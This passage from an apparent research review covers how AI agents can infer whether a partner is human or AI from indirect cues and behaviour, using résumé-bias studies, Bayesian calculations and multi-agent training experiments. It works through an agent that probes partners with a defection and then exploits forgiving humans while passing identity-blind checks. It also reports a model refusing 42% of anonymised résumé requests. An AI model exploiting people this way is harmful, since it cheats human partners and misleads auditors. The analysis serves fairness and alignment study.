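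Examining a system's intermediate steps can reveal discrimination that its outcomes don't show. Datta and colleagues describe a bank that lends to people in mostly white postcodes and masks this by also offering loans to people who have shown little interest and will probably decline. The delivery agent could similarly cooperate only on large orders with partners who never mistype, and only on small orders with partners who do. If half of all orders are large, it cooperates half the time with everyone, so the cooperation gap is zero. Yet most humans would get its cooperation only when little was at stake.

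The drawback is that the auditor needs to read the program. Datta and colleagues prove that no definition based purely on how outputs depend on inputs can satisfy four seemingly reasonable requirements. One is that computing an attribute from other inputs and then using it should count the same as using it directly. Another is that a program whose inputs are independent of an attribute should not count as using a proxy for it.

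The method handles decision trees, random forests and linear models, which break down into readable steps. An agent's policy is usually a large neural network, which does not break down this way. The search can also miss large groups of proxies that have a weak influence individually but a strong influence together. An agent that combines many small habits of its partners would likely rely on such proxies.

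### Résumés without names

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested what language models can recover from résumés that contain no names. They collected 100 job descriptions in Singapore and had a language model write a plausible résumé for each. They then made 40 more versions of each résumé, for a total of 4,100 including the originals. Each new version added only four lines, on languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These lines suggested a man or a woman who was Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian, with five versions for each of the eight combinations. One version for an Indian man listed English and Tamil, the cricket team, sports coaching for underprivileged youths, and console gaming.

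Tan and colleagues asked models to guess each candidate's ethnicity and gender and scored the guesses by F1. For the Malay group, precision (*P*) is the share of résumés labelled Malay that belong to the group, and recall (*R*) is the share of the group's résumés that the model labels Malay. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is high only if both rates are high. The ethnicity score is the average F1 over the four groups. A model that called every candidate Chinese would score 0.10. The models tested scored 0.925 to 0.997 for ethnicity and 0.911 to 0.980 for gender. Thirty-two professionals in Singapore did about as well, scoring 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.96 for gender.

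To find out which lines were responsible, Tan and colleagues deleted them one at a time and repeated the test. The table gives the results for one model, Gemini 3 Flash.

| Lines remaining | Ethnicity F1 | Gender F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.972 | 0.980 |
| Languages, activities, volunteering | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.861 |
| Languages, activities | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.774 |
| Languages | about 0.97–0.99 | 0.474 |
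| None | 0.130 | 0.472 |

The gender column shows how weak cues add up. The languages line is no help in guessing gender, but each further line makes the guess more reliable. The languages line alone is enough to guess ethnicity.

Tan and colleagues always deleted the languages line last, so the score of 0.130 is for résumés with none of the four lines. Deleting the languages line alone would probably not hide a candidate's ethnicity, because some of the other lines mention volunteering at a mosque or Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance. If those lines do reveal ethnicity, the encoding is redundant in the sense that Dwork and colleagues described.

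Eighteen models then judged the candidates. In one test, a model compared a version with the added lines against the original and picked the stronger candidate. In the other, it scored every résumé from 1 to 100, and Tan and colleagues counted how often each group received the top score for a job. The average gap between the best-treated and worst-treated groups was 6.5 percentage points in the comparisons and 6.3 in the top scores. Chinese men ranked highest overall. Indian candidates did worst in the comparisons and Malay women in the scoring. Tan and colleagues found similar rankings across models, which chance would not produce, though it would produce some gap between the best and worst of eight groups.

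Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce the gap. The average gap rose to 7.2 points in both tests, but individual models moved in both directions. In the comparisons, the gap shrank for nine models and grew for nine. In the scoring, it shrank for eight and grew for ten. Both results are consistent with no effect.

The experiment establishes what Tschantz calls capacity, use and impact. The guesses show that the added lines can predict ethnicity and gender. The versions of each résumé differed only in those lines, so the lines must have caused the differences in outcome.

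Capacity-induced use is harder to establish, because a model might value Mandarin in a Singapore office without inferring anything about who speaks it. Tan and colleagues reduced this problem by leaving out jobs that required a particular language. They also tested four models on a version in which only the languages line varied. The candidate with the Chinese-associated languages still won most often in every model, and the gap between the best and worst groups ranged from 0.8 to 13.3 points. The robotics club therefore can't fully explain the preference, though the usefulness of Mandarin still might.

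The added lines are also deliberate stereotypes, so the experiment measures how models react to strong cues. The rate of discrimination against real applicants could be quite different.

### A case where deleting the label worked

In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) found that deleting names from résumés removed almost all of a gender effect in language models' scores. They converted 60 résumés into the standard Japanese format and gave each one to five models under 12 male and 12 female first names, always with the surname Sato. On a scale of 1 to 10, the models scored candidates with female names 0.16 points higher on average.

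Telling the models, in Japanese, to disregard the candidate's name and gender made no significant difference, but replacing the name with a placeholder significantly reduced the advantage for female names. That advantage was 0.139 points when the name was visible, and the placeholder reduced it by 0.135 points, or 97%.

The design guaranteed this result, because the male and female versions of a résumé differed only in the name, and deleting it made the two prompts identical. Hoffstedde and colleagues acknowledge that any remaining difference was noise. The experiment therefore cannot show how well deleting names would work on real applications, where men and women may also list different hobbies or describe themselves differently. It does show that the models reacted to the name, and that telling them to ignore a label is a poor substitute for deleting it.

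GPT-4o refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, so Hoffstedde and colleagues had to leave that model out of the analysis. A designer who replaces a partner's name or type with an obvious blank should check that the blank does not change the agent's behaviour in some other way.

### When blindness works

Deleting a label works when the decision-maker learns the attribute mainly from that label. In the Japanese experiment, the label was the only source. The Singapore experiment had no names to delete, and a line about languages was enough to reveal ethnicity.

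Total variation distance, which limits the size of the cooperation gap, measures this. After the names were removed, the distance between the male and female versions of the Japanese résumés was zero, so a model could treat them differently only by chance. The distance between human and AI partners in conversation can be large. Ju and Aral's participants judged 94.5% of AI partners to be AIs, but also 42.6% of human partners, so the distance between the two kinds of conversation was at least the difference, about 52 percentage points. An agent that noticed only what these participants noticed could therefore have a cooperation gap of that size without any label.

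Whether it would have such a gap depends on what training rewards. Ceccon and colleagues examined this by corrupting the training data of models that did not receive the protected attribute as an input. In the income dataset, where that attribute was gender, they recorded every high-earning woman in the training data as a low earner, then tested the model on accurate records. The model's success rate at identifying high earners was 8 percentage points higher for men than for women before the corruption, and 55 points higher after it.

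The same corruption had much less effect where proxies were weak. In the employment records, where the other inputs reveal little about race, the gap went from 5 points to 9, a change that was not statistically significant. The model learned from the false records, but its errors affected both groups, so its success rate fell for the advantaged group as well. The corruption also widened the gap less in the income data when Ceccon and colleagues removed the strongest proxies.

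For an agent, the equivalent of corrupted records is a training pool in which cooperation earns less reward with humans than with AIs. This can happen even when the reward ignores the partner's identity, and strong proxies would let the agent act on the difference. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026) similarly argues that, in lending, complex proxies for group membership are likely to be critical for predicting creditworthiness if it differs between groups.

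Language models are an especially difficult case because they have already learned a great deal about how different people write and live. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* reports an argument by Anthis and colleagues that general-purpose language models cannot satisfy fairness through unawareness, in part because they can infer group membership from their inputs. This standard is stricter than the usual definition, which forbids only explicit use of the attribute. But it fits the definition's purpose better, since a model that can infer the attribute is not unaware of it in any useful sense.

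### From résumés to partners

The comparison between applicants and partners holds best when the agent and its partner communicate in text. A chat, like a résumé, contains many small details that correlate with who wrote it, and the designer who deletes the label has little control over them. The comparison is weaker in a simple prisoner's dilemma, where the agent sees only moves and two types of partner may play alike for many rounds.

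Cues to partner type may also be less stable than cues to ethnicity or gender. Developers replace language models every few months, and a model can add typing errors on request. An agent that learned in training to treat clean spelling as a sign of an AI could misidentify newer partners. It might then cooperate less with AIs that make typing errors and more with humans who spell carefully, which would shrink the average gap between its treatment of humans and AIs without making that treatment fairer.

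Partners also respond to how the agent treats them, whereas a résumé stays the same after a rejection. Suppose an agent defects against a slow typist who would otherwise have cooperated throughout. If the typist retaliates, the history contains a defection by the typist, which looks like a good reason for the agent to keep defecting. An auditor who saw only the later rounds might conclude that the agent was reciprocating fairly.

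The largest difference is that an agent can seek out information, while a program that screens résumés has to work with the document it receives. The agent can ask a question that humans and AIs tend to answer differently, or defect once early in the game to see how its partner reacts.

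## Reading the partner's type from behaviour, and when it pays

An agent that isn't told its partner's type can estimate it by working out which type was more likely to produce the behaviour it has seen. Whether training leads the agent to act on the estimate depends on whether doing so earns more reward.

### Bayes' rule for the partner's type

Bayes' rule combines a belief held before seeing the evidence, called the prior, with the evidence itself. In terms of odds, it is

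P(H | *x*) / P(A | *x*) = [P(H) / P(A)] × [P(*x* | H) / P(*x* | A)]

where *x* is the interaction history. The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the history is with a human partner than with an AI.

In the tit-for-tat example, partners always cooperate except when they defect by mistake, which humans do in 10% of rounds and AIs in 2%. Each mistake multiplies the odds that the partner is human by 0.10/0.02 = 5, and each round without a mistake multiplies them by 0.90/0.98, or about 0.918. Three mistakes in 20 rounds therefore give a likelihood ratio of 5³ × 0.918¹⁷, or about 29. If half of all partners are human, the prior odds are 1 and the probability that this partner is human is 97%.

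| Mistakes in 20 rounds | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a human |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.18 | 15% |
| 1 | 0.99 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.4 | 84% |
| 3 | 29 | 97% |

A clean record is weaker evidence than three mistakes, because 12% of humans would also get through 20 rounds without a mistake. The prior matters too, since three mistakes raise the probability that a partner is human to 97% if half of partners are human, but only to 77% if one in ten is.

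The two error rates are invented, but real ones may be close. *Playing Against the Machine* fitted standard strategies to the moves of people and of GPT-5.2 in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. People departed from their best-fitting strategy in 9% to 17% of rounds, depending on the condition, and GPT-5.2 did so in 2% to 3%. Some of these departures were probably deliberate moves that the strategies didn't allow for.

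*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (2017), a survey, calls inferring a partner's type from its behaviour "type-based reasoning" and traces it to Harsanyi's 1967 work in game theory. In that literature, a "type" specifies the probability of every action a player could take after every history, which is much finer than the distinction between humans and AIs. The modelling agent starts with a prior over several types and updates it after each action. According to the survey, the agent can often identify the right type after only a few observations, as long as that type, or one similar enough, is among the candidates.

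If the partner's true type isn't among the candidates, more evidence can make the agent's inference worse. *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours* (2015) treats wrong candidates as one of the main concerns about the method. Suppose a careful human makes mistakes in 4% of rounds, or about 12 in 300. After 300 rounds, an agent that assumes a mistake rate of 10% for humans and 2% for AIs will put the probability that this partner is human at 0.5%. After 20 rounds, it would have been less confident and so less wrong.

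### How large the cooperation gap can get

The total variation distance between the histories that humans and AIs produce is

TV = ½ Σₓ |P(*x* | H) − P(*x* | A)|

It is 0 if both types produce every history equally often, and 1 if no history can come from both. The cooperation gap in any round cannot exceed it. A policy reaches this limit if it cooperates after every history that is more common with AIs and defects after all the others.

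The distance also determines how well anyone could guess the partner's type. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that the lowest possible error rate for such guesses, averaged over the two groups, is ½(1 − TV). The table applies this to partners with error rates of 10% and 2%.

| Rounds observed | Largest possible gap | Best accuracy at guessing the type |
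|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 points | 54% |
| 5 | 31 points | 66% |
| 10 | 47 points | 73% |
| 20 | 55 points | 77% |
| 50 | 81 points | 90% |
| 100 | 93 points | 96% |

A short interaction therefore gives some protection, even from an agent that would discriminate if it could, but this protection is almost gone by round 100.

The same result also works in reverse. If an agent has a gap of 30 points in some round, an observer who sees only whether it cooperated can guess its partner's type with 65% accuracy. Only a distance of zero, where humans and AIs produce exactly the same histories, rules out a gap for every possible policy.

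An agent can come very close to the largest possible gap without estimating its partner's type. The agent that stops cooperating for good after its partner's first defection has a gap of 54.6 points in round 21, when the maximum for any policy is 54.8. An auditor who measured that gap might reasonably suspect that the agent had learned to recognise humans, when it had only learned to stop cooperating after a defection.

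### The agent's own moves shape the evidence

An interaction history contains the agent's actions as well as the partner's. The agent's own action probabilities cancel out of the likelihood ratio, because after a given history it would have acted in the same way whichever type it was facing. That leaves

P(*x* | H) / P(*x* | A) = Πₜ P(*b*ₜ | *x*ₜ, H) / P(*b*ₜ | *x*ₜ, A)

where *b*ₜ is the partner's move in round *t* and *x*ₜ is the history up to that point. But the agent's moves still decide which situations the partner has to respond to, and some situations reveal much more than others.

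Suppose humans always cooperate and AIs play tit-for-tat. An agent that cooperates in every round will see the same history with both, however long it plays, so the total variation distance is 0. If it defects once, the partner's next move reveals the partner's type, and the distance rises to 1. The limit on the cooperation gap therefore depends on the agent's policy as well as on its partners.

Experimenters face the same problem. In *Playing Against the Machine*, only rounds after a defection could help distinguish unconditional cooperators from people who would retaliate. When people could chat with the AI before every round, both sides cooperated so much that only 16% of rounds were informative.

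A designer can build an agent to seek evidence about its partner. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) tests one such method as a baseline. The robot plans actions that should reveal as much as possible about a person's goal, while a second term in its objective favours actions that suit the goal it estimates is most likely. According to the paper, such a robot may over-explore, visiting states it is uncertain about even when they are unlikely to reveal the goal. An agent trained purely on reward has no separate term for gathering information, so it will test its partners only if what it learns raises its reward by more than the testing lowers it.

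### Two systems built to infer types

Ghosh, Mahdavi and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Deployment of Robust AI Agents for Human-Machine Partnerships*, designed an assistant that adapts to new users. It trains with rewards and users of known types, but after deployment it sees only what the user does. They proved that an agent restricted to one fixed policy can do arbitrarily worse than an agent that knows the user's type.

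The first algorithm, AdaptPool, computes a best response to each of many user types in advance. It then estimates a new user's type from their actions and switches to the stored policy for the nearest type. The second, AdaptDQN, trains a single neural network that takes the estimated type as an input. AdaptDQN in effect restores the label, except that the agent infers it from its own observations.

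Ghosh and colleagues tested both algorithms in a game on a five-by-five grid, where the assistant helped a simulated user collect two kinds of fruit without getting in the way. A user's type was the value, from −1 to 1, that they placed on each kind of fruit. Across 441 types, both algorithms did far better in the worst case than three policies that didn't adapt. Two of those three were the best fixed policies the researchers could find. They avoided all the fruit, which prevented very bad results but didn't help users who wanted some.

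The estimates were sometimes badly wrong, usually because users with different values behaved the same way. The adaptive algorithms still beat the fixed policies in these cases. The simulated users did not react to the assistant, so it could not have learned more by testing them, as an agent could with people who do react.

Han, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Classifying Ambiguous Identities in Hidden-Role Stochastic Games with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a setting where players have more reason to be suspicious. In the card game Red-10, the red tens determine how the four players split into two teams, and at first the players don't know who is on which side. Han and colleagues built an agent with two networks. The relation network uses the history of play to compute a confidence level that each other player is a teammate. The danger network estimates how risky it would be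 to trust the wrong player, and its training target is the share of the game that has passed. The agent cooperates with a player if its confidence exceeds the risk, so it needs more evidence as the game goes on.

The complete system won 71.9% of the time against a version without these two networks. When Han and colleagues replaced only the danger network with a constant, the complete system beat that version just 53% to 55% of the time, so most of the advantage seems to have come from recognising teammates. Some of the evidence came from the cards rather than from playing style, since a player who puts down a red ten reveals their team.

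When the relation network had little evidence, it also tended to trust the player who moved before the agent and distrust the player who moved after. Han and colleagues think this is because the next player has to beat the agent's cards, which looks hostile whichever team that player is on. Human players apparently make the same mistake. An agent that negotiates by chat could make a similar one if it took a slow or clumsy reply as a sign of bad faith.

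Both systems used information that identity-blind training would withhold. Ghosh and colleagues computed a best response for each known type, and Han and colleagues trained the relation network on the players' true identities. Experiments by Weis and colleagues show that agents can also learn to distinguish between partners with reward as their only training signal.

### What a label is worth when the reward is blind

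Even when the reward is identity-blind, a label identifying the partner as human or AI helps the agent earn more reward if no single policy is a best response to both.

Suppose 40% of partners are humans who always cooperate and 60% are AIs that play tit-for-tat. The payoffs are again those of the donation game. Each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, so a payoff of 1 in every round adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

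An agent that always cooperates earns 2 × 10 = 20 with every partner. With a label, it could defect against every human for 4 × 10 = 40 and cooperate with every AI for 20. That averages 0.4 × 40 + 0.6 × 20 = 28, so the label is worth 8.

An agent that isn't told whether its partner is human can defect once to test whether the partner retaliates. It defects in round one, cooperates in round two while the partner responds, and from round three on defects only against partners who did not retaliate.

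- With a human, it earns 4 in round one, 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in round two, and 0.81 × 40 = 32.4 from then on, for a total of 38.2.
- With an AI, it earns 4 in round one. It loses 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 in round two, when the AI retaliates. Because it cooperated in round two, the AI cooperates again in round three, and steady cooperation is then worth 0.81 × 20 = 16.2. The total is 18.4.

| Policy | With a human | With an AI | Average |
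|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Always defect | 40 | 4 | 18.4 |
| Defect once, then exploit those who didn't retaliate | 38.2 | 18.4 | 26.3 |
| Use the label | 40 | 20 | 28 |

Probing earns 6.3 more than cooperating with everyone, which recovers 79% of the label's benefit. No policy without the label does better. The agent learns nothing until it defects, so waiting only delays the gain. Defecting again in round two lowers the average slightly, to 26.2.

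The designer of this agent met every requirement of identity-blind training, yet the agent cooperates with AIs in every round except the first, and with humans only in round two. A human partner's total falls from 20 to −16.4, while an AI partner's falls only from 20 to 17.8.

The agent learns its partner's strategy from the probe, not whether the partner is human. It would therefore cooperate with a human who retaliated and exploit an AI that did not. It treats humans worse as a group only to the extent that they are more forgiving than AIs, so the size of the problem depends on how humans and AIs play.

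### How people play when they know their partner is an AI

*Playing Against the Machine* provides some of the best evidence on this. Between March and June 2026, 234 people in two British laboratories played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas each, against either GPT-5.2 or another participant. After every round there was an 80% chance of another one. If both players cooperated, each got 30 points, and if both defected, each got 17. If only one defected, that player got 37 and the other got nothing.

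The instructions truthfully told participants whether they were playing an AI chatbot or another person. Some participants who faced the AI could not chat with it, some could chat only before the first round, and some could chat before every round. Participants who faced another person could chat before every round. The table gives the estimated share of people who followed each strategy. Grim trigger means cooperating until the partner first defects, then defecting for good. "Other" combines two strategies that can return to cooperation after punishing a defection.

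| Strategy | AI partner, no chat | AI partner, chat before first round | AI partner, chat before every round | Human partner, chat before every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 40% | 2% | 6% | 5% |
| Always cooperate | 6% | 14% | 40% | 15% |
| Tit-for-tat | 9% | 8% | 0% | 40% |
| Grim trigger | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Other | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Unconditional cooperation was the most common strategy against the AI only when people could chat before every round. Without chat, 40% of people always defected against the AI. The result therefore applies to a fairly specific situation, though a common one for agents that negotiate in text.

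GPT-5.2 played most like tit-for-tat in every condition. It was also less forgiving than people. Without chat, it almost always punished a defection, for 2.4 rounds on average and usually until the game ended. People who could chat before every round did not punish defections in 68% of cases.

The payoffs and estimated strategies roughly show what an agent would earn by defecting in every round, compared with playing tit-for-tat. The figures below are expected points per game with chat before every round, and do not account for mistakes.

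| Partner | Agent always defects | Agent plays tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|
| Human who knows the agent is an AI | 148 | 145 |
| Human who is playing another human | 119 | 146 |
| GPT-5.2 | 128 | 150 |

An agent that defected against GPT-5.2 would lose 22 points a game. Against people who knew they were playing an AI, it would do slightly better by defecting than by reciprocating, and those who always cooperated would get nothing. Defecting against people who were playing other people would have been very unprofitable. So people who know they are playing an AI are exploitable partly because of that knowledge, and withholding information from the agent does not change that.

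The agent would also have to recognise the humans, which the chat made easy. Before any given round, people set out an explicit rule for the game, such as a promise to copy the partner's last move, in only 3% of their statements. The figure for people and the AI together was 42%, which implies about 80% for the AI. With equal numbers of human and AI partners, a statement that contains such a rule is 96% likely to come from an AI, and a statement without one is 83% likely to come from a human. An agent could thus make a good guess before its first move. (How well language models do this in practice is a separate question.)

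The 3-point advantage from defecting against humans is fragile. It would disappear if about 3% of people played grim trigger instead of always cooperating, and the estimated share who always cooperated has a much larger standard error, 12 percentage points. The difference in that share between AI and human partners also narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). Few rounds followed a defection, so many of the estimated unconditional cooperators may never have had a reason to retaliate.

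With chat before every round, GPT-5.2 was the first to defect in no more than six of 378 games. So nobody knows how long these people would have kept cooperating with an AI that kept exploiting them, though most would presumably have stopped at some point. The contrast with GPT-5.2 is better supported than the 3-point advantage, because an agent that defected against GPT-5.2 would lose 15% of its earnings. On these figures, an agent would risk little by testing a partner it believed was human, and a good deal more by testing an AI.

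### When the incentive disappears

If humans and AIs respond to the agent in the same way, knowing the partner's type doesn't help it. Suppose 40% of humans and 40% of AIs always cooperated and everyone else played tit-for-tat. The agent would still probe its partners and exploit the same share of each type, so the cooperation gap would be zero even though some partners were exploited.

Some evidence suggests that people do not always treat AIs differently from humans. In the public goods game of *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, labelling the bot an AI changed people's average contributions by less than 5 tokens out of 100, if it changed them at all. Participants saw only the group's total, and the experimenters suspect that the label might matter more if people could see what the AI did. An agent in such a group would also be unable to tell which member had responded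 to its defection. The experiment compared only people's responses to two labels, so it does not show whether an agent would get the same responses from real AIs as from people.

Probing also stops being worthwhile if partners punish it severely. Suppose 40% of partners always cooperate, as before, but the other 60% play grim trigger, which means they never cooperate again after one defection. Probing then earns an average of 16.6, constant defection 18.4, and cooperating with everyone 20, so the agent does best by always cooperating. Constant defection would do better only if more than 44% of partners always cooperated.

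*Melting Pot 2.0* (2022), a set of test scenarios for multi-agent learning, includes partners that retaliate forever after one defection or after two. It also includes partners that defect from the start and switch to tit-for-tat only if the agent punishes them. These last partners will exploit an agent that always cooperates, as happened to the humans in the example above.

David Gladstein's program TESTER probed its opponents in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's second computer tournament, where submitted programs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. TESTER defected on its first move, as Axelrod-Python's *Source code for axelrod.strategies.axelrod_second* documents. If the opponent ever defected, TESTER cooperated and then played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it kept defecting about half the time. It came 46th out of 63.

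Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, ran the surviving programs 25,000 times. TESTER, which originally came 46th, rose to 36th, still in the bottom half. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the reruns. Successful programs tended to retaliate against defection, so TESTER could exploit few of them, but we can't tell from its rank alone how much the opening probe hurt its score.

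The runner-up's results suggest that a program can benefit from studying its opponent without defecting unprovoked. Otto Borufsen's program, which won 31% of the reruns, mostly played tit-for-tat. Every 25 moves it checked whether the opponent seemed to be moving at random or hardly ever cooperating, and if so it switched to defecting. Defection is the best response to a random player because the program's moves can't influence that player's next move. Defection is also the best response to an unconditional cooperator for the same reason, but Borufsen's program did not exploit such players.

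Severe punishment deters probing, but an agent can still use cues that it sees without probing. Suppose that 60% of humans and 10% of AIs always cooperate, that everyone else plays grim trigger, and that half of all partners are human. Then 35% of partners always cooperate, which is below the 44% threshold for defecting, so an agent that can't tell humans from AIs will cooperate with everyone. But it will gain by defecting against any partner it believes is human with a probability above 69%. If a partner's opening messages show three independent habits, each found in 60% of humans and 40% of AIs, that probability is already 77%. In such a population, typing style could matter more than anything the partner does in the game.

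The incentive also disappears if the agent's reward gives enough weight to the partner's losses. With a weight *w* on the partner's payoff, cooperating with an unconditional cooperator instead of exploiting it changes the agent's total by −2 + 4*w* a round, as before, so cooperating is better whenever *w* is above 0.5.

Probing stops being worthwhile at a lower weight *w* on partners' earnings than exploiting known humans does, because probing also harms partners who retaliate. In the example with 40% humans and 60% AIs, probing raises the agent's own earnings by 6.3 and lowers its partners' by an average of 15.9, so it is worthwhile only if *w* is below about 0.4. Between 0.4 and 0.5, an agent without a label would cooperate with everyone, but it would start exploiting humans if a label or another cue identified them without probing. A designer who tested the agent only in a prisoner's dilemma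 without such cues would miss this.

Above 0.5, the agent has no reason to exploit either type, even if it knows which one it is facing. Its skill at inference can then help the partner. Ghosh and colleagues designed an assistant that earned its reward by collecting the fruit the user valued, so the better it understood the user, the more it helped.

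## What trained agents do when the partner's identity is withheld

Several research groups have trained agents without telling them who their partners were, and in some cases this made the agents more cooperative. All the training partners were programs, so the results show how withholding identity affects learning, but not how the agents would treat people.

### A training pool without identifiers

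Weis and colleagues used a prisoner's dilemma of 100 rounds, with payoffs half those in the donation game above. Each agent was a small sequence model, a neural network that reads a series of events and predicts or chooses the next one. It played half its games against another learning agent and half against a partner with a fixed strategy, whose five probabilities of cooperating were random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent's input did not include which kind of partner it had.

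The researchers tried two training methods. Advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard method, makes a move more likely if it led to more reward than the agent expected. Predictive policy improvement (PPI), their own method, trains a model to predict the whole game, including the agent's own moves and rewards. Before each move, a PPI agent uses the model to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its choice towards the moves that turned out better in the simulation.

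With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other, on average over ten runs. Partway through training, however, an agent that had identified its partner as a fixed strategy unlike tit-for-tat mostly defected. The agents had learned to cooperate more with other learners than with most fixed programs, even though their partners were never labeled.

### From adaptation to cooperation

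Weis and colleagues explain the cooperation between learners as the result of a chain of pressures, and they tested the links separately.

An agent trained only against random fixed strategies adapted quickly when paired with particular ones, moving to the best response to each. Its parameters did not change during a game, so it must have worked out what to do from the interaction history.

An agent that adapts in this way is vulnerable to extortion. An extortionate strategy makes cooperation the partner's best response but gives the extortioner the larger share of the gains. Suppose an extortioner in the donation game always defects after its partner defects and cooperates 80% of the time after its partner cooperates. Each time the partner cooperates, it loses 2 and gets back an average of 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 in the next round. The partner therefore does best by always cooperating, which earns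 it an average of 1.2 a round, while the extortioner earns 4 − 0.8 × 2 = 2.4.

Extortion can push a partner that searches for its best response into cooperating on bad terms, but it has no effect on one that plays the same way whatever happens. To test this, Weis and colleagues froze the adaptive agent and trained new agents against it alone, and they learned to extort it. The PPI extortioner earned about 0.9 a round and the A2C extortioner about 1.25, while steady mutual cooperation earns 1 in their version of the game. The A2C agent's play was irregular, so it may have found a quirk in its particular opponent.

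Two copies of the 80% extortion strategy would drift into mutual defection and earn nothing, because each returns only four-fifths of the other's cooperation. Either could earn 1.2 a round by always cooperating instead, so training on reward pushes both toward cooperation. Weis and colleagues took two agents that had learned extortion and trained them against each other. The agents became more cooperative, both within each game and as training went on. Cooperation was less stable with A2C, where some runs later fell back into mutual defection.

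The mixed pool applies all these pressures at once. The fixed strategies keep every agent adapting, which leaves it open to extortion by other learners. The learners extort each other, and this mutual extortion turns into cooperation. In this account, agents don't need to care about their partners' payoffs to cooperate.

### What happened when the agents had identifiers

In the variant where agents were told each partner's identity at the start of the game, including the exact strategy of any fixed partner, they ended in mutual defection. Weis and colleagues argue that an agent with this information doesn't need to adapt during the game, so other learners can't gain by shaping its behaviour. When two learners meet, they then tend to end up defecting, as independent reinforcement learners usually do in a prisoner's dilemma.

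Agents that trained only against another learner, with no fixed strategies in the pool, also ended in mutual defection. They had no identifiers either, but with one kind of partner there was little to infer. Withholding identity therefore wasn't enough to produce cooperation. (For PPI, this comparison also replaced the games used to pretrain the model with random moves, which could explain part of the difference. A2C had no pretraining and gave the same result.)

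Withholding identity helped the agents cooperate by making them infer who their partners were, which is the same skill they would need to detect a partner's type. If a designer made all partners behave alike, leaving nothing to detect, the pressure to cooperate might also disappear.

The identifiers in this experiment also revealed far more than a human or AI label would. An agent told only that its partner is human still has to work out how this particular human plays, so it might keep adapting, and the pressures that led to cooperation might still affect it. Weis and colleagues did not test a label that gave only the partner's type, so their result doesn't show that such a label would cause defection.

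In *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026) tested an identifier that does not reveal a partner's strategy. Thirty-two learning agents repeatedly chose partners and played a prisoner's dilemma with them. An agent could see its partner's last 1, 5 or 10 moves, including moves against others. In half the settings, it also saw a number that identified the partner as an individual. Son and colleagues ran each setting 20 times for 200,000 rounds.

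When agents saw only one past move, adding the number reduced mutual cooperation to less than 30% of interactions, significantly less than in any setting without numbers. When they saw five or ten moves, mutual cooperation was above 50% even with the number, and the difference was no longer significant.

Son and colleagues think the number helped defectors more than cooperators. Few agents choose a defector, so it mostly plays the partner it has picked and only has to learn that it gains by exploiting that one individual. Many agents choose a cooperator, so it has to learn to retaliate against each defector separately. With longer records, agents relied less on the number and more on general rules about behaviour.

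Longer records had their own drawback because they delayed cooperation. Without the number, mutual cooperation spread within about 50,000 rounds when agents saw one past move, but took about 100,000 rounds to peak when they saw five or ten. A single cooperative move doesn't reveal whether a player would retaliate, but a longer record often does, because players who retaliate have defections in their records. Defectors could therefore use the longer record somewhat like a label, to pick out players who never retaliated and exploit them for about 50,000 more rounds. The final level of cooperation was about the same.

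These numbers identified individuals, while the proposal for identity-blind training concerns types. Son and colleagues leave labels for groups to future research.

### Hiding how much the partner cares

In an older experiment, at OpenAI, agents were uncertain about each other's motives. Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, gave each agent a reward that mixed its own payoff with its partner's, in random proportions that changed from game to game. A matrix held the proportions, with a row for each agent. One possible matrix is:

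| | Weight on agent 1's payoff | Weight on agent 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1's reward** | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| **Agent 2's reward** | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Baker used the same payoffs as the donation game above. If agent 1 cooperates and agent 2 defects, the payoffs are −2 and 4. Agent 1's reward is 0.6 × (−2) + 0.4 × 4 = 0.4, and agent 2's is 0.1 × (−2) + 0.9 × 4 = 3.4. In any single round, cooperating raises agent 1's reward by 0.4 compared with defecting, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 lowers its own reward by 1.4 if it cooperates. An agent gains from cooperating in a single round if its weight on the other's payoff is above one third.

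To build the matrix, Baker divided the agents into groups at random. Agents in different groups put no weight on each other's payoffs, so an agent alone in its group was purely selfish. Within a group, Baker set each weight to a random number between 0 and 1, then rescaled each row to add up to 1.

The agents could not see the matrix directly. For each weight, an agent received a reading with random noise added, along with that reading's noise level. The noise levels were also random, up to a maximum that Baker set, and differed between agents. Agent 2 might see agent 1's weight of 0.4 as 0.9 and know only that the reading was unreliable, while agent 1 had an accurate reading of it. A badly informed agent has good reason to watch its partner's behavior, since a partner that cooperates may have a motive to keep cooperating.

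Baker then tested the agents in the selfish game, with no weight on each other's payoffs and no noise. Agents trained in this game from the start defected against each other throughout, while those trained with random weights and noise cooperated with each other. The cooperating agents also defected more often against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. This reciprocity appeared sooner when the maximum noise was higher.

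In another set of runs, Baker made the weights within a group nearly equal, so two agents shared either everything or nothing. Without noise, reciprocity never appeared in these runs. Each agent knew for certain whether its partner was a teammate, so it could decide what to do without looking at its partner's behaviour. In the experiment by Weis and colleagues, agents with full identifiers were in much the same position.

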